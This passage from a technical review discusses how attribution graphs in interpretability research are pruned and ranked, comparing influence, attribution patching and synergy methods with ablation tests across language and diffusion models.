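Ameisen and colleagues tested whether influence, a property of the graph, predicts what happens in the model. On 20 prompts, they removed every feature in turn and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They then correlated the logarithm of this effect with the logarithm of each of three candidate measures of importance. Influence predicted the effect best, followed by the weight of the feature's direct edge to the logit, and then the feature's activation.

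In a second test, also on 20 prompts, the researchers removed one feature, recorded how much the activation of each later feature changed relative to its original value, and compared these changes with the influences in $B$. The average Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the values, was 0.72. In the three graphs they plotted, few pairs of features had a large influence and no effect, or a large effect and little influence.

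If the researchers kept the attention weights fixed, as in their other perturbation experiments, direct edges were again nearly certain to pass, which would explain part of this agreement. They also had to choose which layers to apply each removal to, and they call that choice arbitrary too.

Mazur and colleagues ran a similar test with fewer restrictions. They removed each graph's 30 most influential features one at a time from the original image model, let the attention weights and normalisation scales change in response, and measured the change in the other 29 features. On 30 graphs, the Spearman correlation was 0.66 or 0.69, depending on how much of the graph they had computed. Both values are slightly below 0.72, but the models are too different for a close comparison.

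These results support using influence to rank the nodes, but not any particular cut-off, because each test removed one feature at a time and pruning removes thousands together. The ablations also ignored the direction of each effect, so a feature that lowered another by the predicted amount would have counted as just as good a match as one that raised it by that amount.

### Building only part of the graph

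For long prompts, even building the full graph before pruning it can take too much computation, because the number of active features grows with prompt length. Hanna and colleagues point out that the matrix of edge weights also becomes too large to store. Their library lets users limit the number of feature nodes, with a default limit of 7,500.

Ameisen and colleagues have an adaptive procedure for this case:

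1. Compute the edges into the logits.
2. Calculate the influence of every node found so far, treating nodes whose own inputs are still unknown as errors.
3. Choose the most influential of these unexplored nodes and compute the edges into them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the graph has the chosen number of explored nodes.

In the small graph, the first step finds F1, F2 and F3, with influences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Exploring F1 reveals E1. Exploring F2 reveals E2 and raises F1's influence to 0.75. If the search stops there, E2's estimated influence is 0.15 instead of its true value of 0.25, because its path through F3 is still unknown. Estimated influences can only rise as the search continues, so a node that acts through many unexplored features may look unimportant until late in the search.

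Mazur and colleagues rely on this kind of search because an image has 1,024 positions. They limit it to 1,000 backward passes per graph, which takes about 40 minutes on a high-end GPU. They put features that the search found but didn't explore into special error nodes, so the total still includes their contribution. On the 30 graphs mentioned above, raising the limit from 500 passes to 1,500 increased the correlation with ablation only from 0.66 to 0.69, while the average number of nodes left after pruning doubled from 317 to 652.

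### Losses before and after pruning

The diffusion graphs show how much of the missing explanation is due to pruning. FLUX.1 refines noise into an image over several steps. It has separate residual streams for text and image, which interact through attention. Mazur and colleagues explain the pre-activation of one transcoder feature at a time, so the target is a feature instead of a logit.

They keep the 80% and 98% thresholds but change the rules in three ways. They rank text nodes and image nodes separately, because a single ranking could delete all the nodes of one type at some layers. They always keep error nodes. Within each stream, they continue selecting nodes until the selection reaches 80%, so this rule would have kept F2 in the small example.

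For 86 graphs, they divided the target's input (leaving out constant terms) into five parts. The table gives the average shares.

| Part of the target's input | All graphs | Text targets | Image targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 61.6% | 84.1% | 46.1% |
| Input embeddings | 9.5% | 5.9% | 11.9% |
| Error nodes | 19.3% | 3.5% | 30.1% |
| Lost to small cut-offs while building the graph | 4.7% | 0.7% | 7.5% |
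| Lost to pruning | 5.0% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

For image targets, error nodes and the early cut-offs account for 37.6% of the input, and pruning for only 4.4%. Loosening the pruning threshold would therefore help very little. Better transcoders or a longer search might help more, but the published shares combine transcoder errors with unexplored features, so we can't tell which is the bigger problem. For text targets, however, pruning removes 5.8%, more than the 4.2% in error nodes and early cut-offs.

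The figures for pruning probably understate what it removes, because positive and negative edges cancel. If pruning deletes one edge of 6 and another of −5, the recorded loss is 1. In some graphs, pruning brought the sum of the remaining edges closer to the correct total, which Mazur and colleagues rightly dismiss as an artefact of the measure. The shares also cover only the edges that lead directly into the target, so a feature that loses most of its own inputs still counts in full if its edge to the target remains.

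### Fixed feature budgets

A share-based threshold lets the number of nodes vary from prompt to prompt. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) fix the number instead, because each feature kept adds to the time and money needed to describe features with a language model. They used cross-layer transcoders for two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, and kept between 50 and 800 features per prompt, counting a feature once for each token position.

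Their main ranking adapts attribution patching to features that write to several layers. For a feature $f$ at position $t$, it multiplies the change in activation between two prompts, $\Delta a_f(t)$, by the vector $W_f^{(s)}$ that the feature writes at each place $s$ and by the gradient of the target $M$ there:

$$S(f,t) = \sum_s \big( \Delta a_f(t)\, W_f^{(s)} \big)^{\top} \frac{\partial M}{\partial h_s(t)}$$

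Here $h_s(t)$ is the residual stream at that place. Chen and colleagues compared this ranking with four others by measuring how far the predictions of the pruned replacement model diverged from the original model's. These are the averages for Llama-3.2-1B on the indirect-object task, where lower is better:

| Ranking | 50 features | 100 features | 200 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of activation | 1.59 | 1.52 | 1.32 |
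| Exact patching, one feature at a time | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.22 |
| RelP | 1.32 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| Attribution patching | 1.33 | 1.13 | 0.85 |
| Attribution patching with synergy | 1.22 | 1.12 | 0.85 |

The three gradient-based rankings perform almost equally well by 200 features, and Chen and colleagues report that the rankings effectively converge from 400 onwards. A large enough set includes most of the useful features whatever their exact order. For sets of that size, the researchers recommend whichever method takes the least compute.

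Exact patching hardly improves beyond 50 features. Removing a single feature often changes nothing because other features compensate, and in Llama an average of only about 255 features per prompt had any measurable effect. The ranking is arbitrary after those. Ranking features by the effect of removing them was the standard that influence had to match in the ablation tests, but here it fails to identify which further features a larger graph should include.

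Rankings can agree and still produce incomplete graphs. With 200 features, the circuits from the gradient-based rankings recovered only 37% to 43% of Llama's logit difference and about 55% of Gemma's. They still did far better than chance, as it took roughly 4,000 features drawn at random from the active ones to match the predictions of 100 well-chosen features.

The synergy version tries to rescue features that matter mainly in combination. For each feature $b$ near the cut-off, it samples eight features $c$ from those already selected and measures

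$$\mathrm{Syn}(b,c) = R(\{b,c\}) - R(\{b\}) - R(\{c\}),$$

where $R$ is how much of the model's performance a set of features restores. Positive synergy moves the feature up the ranking. In one case, this rescued a feature for tokens that begin with "J". It works with a later feature for given names, and the two together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. With 50 features, the synergy version matched what plain attribution patching needed 75 to achieve, but by 200 features the advantage was gone.

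Extra features are also harder to describe. Chen and colleagues had a language model write a description of each feature, then tested whether a second model could use the description to produce text that activates the feature. On a Python docstring completion task, the average score for Llama was 0.71 to 0.77 with 50 features and 0.60 to 0.64 with 100.

Together, the two 2026 studies suggest that how much the ranking matters depends on the size of the graph. After pruning, the diffusion graphs had a median of 310 nodes for image targets and 493 for text targets. These sizes are close to the range where Chen and colleagues' rankings converge, although the models and units differ. The default threshold left only 55 nodes for the acronym prompt, and at about that size their rankings still gave clearly different results. Their comparison did not include influence, so it is unclear how well ranking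 by influence would work with so few nodes.
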